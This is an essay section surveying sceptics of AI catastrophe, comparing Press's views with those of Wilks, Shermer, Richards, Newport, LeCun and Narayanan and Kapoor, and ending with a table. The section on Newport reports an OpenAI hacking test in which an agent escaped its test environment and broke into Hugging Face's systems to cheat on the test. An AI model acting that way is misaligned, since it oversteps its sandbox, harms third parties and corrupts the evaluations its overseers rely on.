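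Press contrasts Google with the modest programmers behind Deep Blue, but IBM had its own showman in Thomas Watson Sr., the head of the company. In *How Steve Jobs and Thomas Watson Sr. Sold AI to the Public*, Press describes how Watson unveiled a giant calculator in January 1948. Watson had it set up behind the windows of IBM's lobby on Madison Avenue, where passers-by stopped to stare, and promised that it would explore the consequences of human thought "to the outermost reaches of time, space, and physical conditions". He also wanted some black columns removed because they spoiled the view, but they held up the building, so IBM retouched them out of the photograph in its brochure.

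Watson was trying to make people like the machine. Such salesmanship frightens people only if they believe what it implies about the machine's abilities, and the right response then is to show that the machine lacks them. Press recommends a Wired article by Tom Simonite that did this for reports that AI had beaten humans at reading. That response was sensible in 2018, but it works only while the claims are exaggerated.

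For most of the field's history, earlier exaggerated claims and false alarms did count against new ones. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* finds that, apart from a brief boom in expert systems in the 1980s, the main theme up to the early 2000s "was disappointment". Methods that did well on toy problems in the laboratory failed in practical use. People worried about AI knew of this record too. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then investigating the risks of advanced AI, and asked whether we should correct today's expectations for the errors in earlier ones.

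Correcting for those errors is harder than it sounds, because a prediction can fail repeatedly and then come true. Press once posted an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum under the title *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner: 1958, 1969 and 2016*. The joke was fair, since the Radio Corporation of America had presented its vision of such cars in January 1958. But driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, more than half a century later than the optimists of 1958 predicted.

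In *Inventing and Fumbling the Future*, Press discusses a 1989 IBM report that predicted a reduced need for travel agents and a flood of worthless information. He grants that such predictions came true, but faults IBM for misjudging how they would come true. IBM had assumed that businesses would adopt the new network first and homes last. Press attributes this assumption to the company's wish for a future that resembled its existing business. IBM's mistake is a good reason to distrust AI companies' predictions about how their products will spread and who will profit, but a weaker reason to think that the products will not become very capable.

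At least one sceptic decided in 2023 that the long run of false alarms was over. According to Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*, the economist Bryan Caplan had made dozens of successful predictions and had a bet running against AI. After seeing GPT-4, Caplan admitted that he had been wrong, though he held off conceding the bet on a technicality. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," he wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." He was referring to the arrival of a capable machine, which the enthusiasts had been looking forward to, so his admission doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

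## How does Press compare with other AI-risk sceptics?

Sceptics of AI catastrophe reach the same conclusion for mostly different reasons. Some, like Press, trace the fear to fiction. Others dispute the logic of the argument, say the alarm distracts from other concerns, or question the motives of the people who raise it. The most recent sceptics base their case on how the technology works. Many sceptics respond to Bostrom by name, which Press did not do in his 2018 columns, and nearly all concede that AI poses some danger.

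### Superintelligence as science fiction

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who worked on language processing, comes closest to Press. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped to revive the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. He traced Bostrom's machine to HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because HAL was the only one of its kind, was good at everything and had a fixed goal that its crew knew nothing about. The two machines are similar, but Wilks offers no evidence that Bostrom took the idea from the film. I. J. Good had already proposed the idea when he advised Kubrick on the film, so the theory may have partly influenced the fiction.

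Unlike Press, Wilks also examined Bostrom's reasoning. He called the equation dI/dt = O/R "decorative" and compared it to Ohm's law for electric current, which has the same form. This is fair, since nobody can measure optimization power or recalcitrance, so the equation can't support a forecast. Wilks was less successful when he complained that Bostrom never explained why a machine that could override its programming would keep one goal forever. Bostrom's explanation is instrumental convergence, though real systems may not be so consistent.

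Wilks advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask whether the writer had hands-on experience of it. That was a useful test in 2019, but Hinton, who has that experience, also warns of the dangers. Wilks also thought that machines with goals had become less central to AI in the age of big data. The spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, has since weakened that objection.

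However, he ended with a warning from the researcher Edward Geist that AI need not be smarter than people to threaten their survival. It could do so just by making the existing threats of the twentieth century "faster, cheaper, and more deadly". Press's columns contain no similar warning.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, took a similar view in October 2026. When Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, suggested that superintelligence was an absurd concept, Jordan preferred to call it "a science-fiction term". He did not object to people discussing it, only to its becoming the dominant subject. He also described the young employees who raise the alarm as naive and inexperienced in engineering, a criticism of them that does not address their argument.

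### Too many ifs

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, doubts that all the steps leading to an AI catastrophe could happen in a row. In Scientific American he quoted the engineer Alan Winfield's list of those steps. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to understand fully how it works, improve itself to superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to turn it off.

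Five conditions sound like a lot, but their number alone proves little. If each has the same probability once the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all five is that probability multiplied by itself five times:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The combined probability is 3% if each step has even odds and 59% if each step is very likely. Other routes to catastrophe would add to either figure. Shermer therefore needs to show that particular steps are unlikely.

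Shermer thought AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage, and that a machine could not want anything without emotions. Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk, replied to a similar article by Shermer in *Skeptic*. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) pointed out that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target, and that people who build suburbs destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they have different aims and much more power. This is a good answer on emotions, and it applies equally to Press's mockery of machines with "killer instincts".

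Torres is less convincing on speed, relying on Good's intelligence explosion and adding that a simulated brain could complete an eight-year doctorate in under five minutes. That figure assumes a brain running about a million times faster than ours. It also leaves out the time that experiments take. Wilks made a similar complaint about Bostrom, that a faster mind would not make the hands faster. Torres conceded that superintelligence might turn out to be an over-hyped risk. Shermer expected people to have time to prepare for powerful AI, whereas Press doubts that machines will ever match human intelligence.

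### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), four AI researchers, including a vice president at Google, granted that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but objected to making this a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so focusing on extinction would take attention away from surveillance, disinformation, biased systems and the effects of AI on workers. They added that rules designed for one danger can make another worse. For example, limits on the open release of models might help to prevent an uncontrollable AI but make it harder to inspect models or break up monopolies.

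*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe items raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce readers' concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe.

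One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence about individuals who have just read a few headlines. But Richards and his co-authors were also worried about legislatures and funders, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at some government actions. It notes that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and concludes that the distraction argument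 is largely unsupported. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. Its examples also can't show what governments would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. The evidence so far counts against a large distraction effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

Richards and his co-authors also argued that people would have several chances to intervene. They said a superintelligence would depend on humans for power and chips until the whole economy ran without people, and could not use weapons of mass destruction unless somebody gave it control of them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get round such obstacles by earning money and manipulating people, which leaves the decision whether to build it as the safest point to intervene. Later chances to intervene also help only if somebody is watching for them, which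 requires some people to take the danger seriously in advance.

### Does alarm serve the companies?

A more cynical explanation is that warnings of catastrophe benefit the people who make them. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observed in 2023 that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried were among the most vocal in warning of an AI apocalypse, and that these warnings kept them in the news. The article allowed that both might believe what they said. O'Sullivan (2025) offers a newer version of this explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in which technology leaders present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect the public from it.

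Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the danger, though they would have every reason to join in the alarm if it were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it "overhyped" in 2018, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft was not at all worried about AGI. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. His public statements became more cheerful as the company grew.

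This record makes it unlikely that the industry invented the alarm, but some individuals may still have exploited it. Altman's change of tone is also consistent with having used fear to attract money and staff and then no longer needing it. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk, which fits either reading, because a company that wanted the public to trust it alone would also resist outside control.

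A critic of the industry offers better evidence of sincerity. Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the prediction and thought that end-of-the-world fantasies had made matters worse, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he valued Coxon's account because it revealed what people inside the companies were thinking. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also refuses to dismiss believers in superintelligence as charlatans, since they include pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records.

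A warning can be right or wrong whether the person giving it is sincere or self-interested. Press's own charge, that the companies exaggerate what their machines can do, is easier to check because anyone can test the machines.

### Newport and the OpenAI incident

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's AI agents could hack. OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking and told the system to pursue advanced attacks. The system broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help it cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies repaired the flaws.

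Like Press, Kaplan blames science fiction for the fear of rebellious machines. Kaplan regards the system's behaviour as obedience because, once free, it finished its task and reported the results. But this kind of obedience is not very reassuring. Bostrom's paperclip maker is obedient too, and OpenAI's system chose to break into another company to finish its task. The incident is still weak evidence for an AI takeover, because OpenAI had asked for attacks and nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that the system resisted correction.

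The computer scientist Cal Newport draws a harsher conclusion about OpenAI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models would not be nearly enough. He still called OpenAI's experiments reckless, comparing them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks belief in superintelligence makes the companies careless, so he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants outside intervention. Press might disagree about intervention, since he blamed hasty regulation for taking radio away from the public.

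Newport seems to worry about the right risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* that agents kept breaking into websites, and that the leading laboratories broadly agreed that cyberattacks were the most immediate threat from AI. Newport is less convincing when he dismisses self-improving AI as a "trope" from the 1960s, because an old idea may be true.

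Some evidence on this appeared two months later. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two, and that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from it and was about to sell shares to the public. The exact figures therefore call for caution. Even so, Newport can no longer treat self-improvement as just rhetoric, although a doubling of speed is much less than an intelligence explosion.

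### LeCun on what text can teach

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI risk. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that OpenAI had designed its test environments badly. He also called AI company heads' warnings of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which counts against the view that the warnings are marketing.

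LeCun's technical argument is that text contains too little about the world. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported his arithmetic. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. A child of four has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes:

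30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both the text and the visual data to 100 terabytes and infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision is much like the next. People blind from birth also become fully intelligent without any visual data.

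In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun described AI takeover as science fiction and said that today's AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is large because much of the work of improving AI consists of writing software. LeCun sounds like Press when he calls takeover fiction, but he has founded a company, AMI Labs, and wants a new kind of AI that understands the physical world. He objects to the current method of building AI, whereas Press doubts the whole ambition.

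### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most developed alternative to Bostrom's picture, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating AI as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) clarifies that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

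In the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. Like Press's remarks about HAL, this explains a belief without refuting it. A more serious objection to the essay is that slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. For example, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face even though no one there had adopted them.

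Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as self-improving AI occurs. That September, commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it had automated, Narayanan denied that an intelligence explosion was close. He pointed to software companies that still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, even though AI writes nearly all their code. He also warned that people could lose control if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop, which he thought regulators should target.

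By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had announced a new organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), whose work will include measuring progress towards AI self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by AI agents. They also want society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, instead of relying only on making AI systems behave as intended. Press shares their interest in the history of technology, but he has not said what would change his mind about AI.

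### The sceptics side by side

Richards and his co-authors, like Narayanan and Kapoor, name developments that would worry them more. For the others, the entries in the table's last column follow from their arguments. In his 2018 columns, Press names no danger from AI that deserves more concern than killer machines, so that cell is blank.

| Sceptic | Main reason | What AI can become | What to worry about instead | What would count against the view |
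|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Fiction, exaggeration and a mistaken view of the mind explain the fear | A tool that sheds new light on what people already know | | A machine that originates knowledge |
| Wilks | Bostrom's machine owes more to fiction than to AI research | Useful and dangerous, but unlikely to become superintelligent as Bostrom imagines | Unemployment and deadlier weapons | Systems that hold on to a goal when their makers try to change it |
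| Shermer | Too many conditions must all come true | A capable machine without wants, reached gradually | Building in safeguards at each stage | Progress too fast for safeguards |
| Richards and colleagues | Attention is limited, and people can intervene in time | Perhaps superintelligent, but dependent on people | Surveillance, manipulation, bias and concentrated power | A fully automated economy, or AI in control of weapons of mass destruction |
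| Newport | Nobody knows how to build superintelligence | A source of steadily better products | Reckless experiments and cyberattacks | AI that makes major advances in AI research by itself |
| LeCun | Text alone cannot teach a machine about the real world | Human-level only with a new design | Poor security and needless public fear | A model trained only on text that masters the physical world |
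| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and institutions limit the speed of change | A transformative general-purpose technology | Weak institutions and too little resilience | AI that improves itself in a closed loop |
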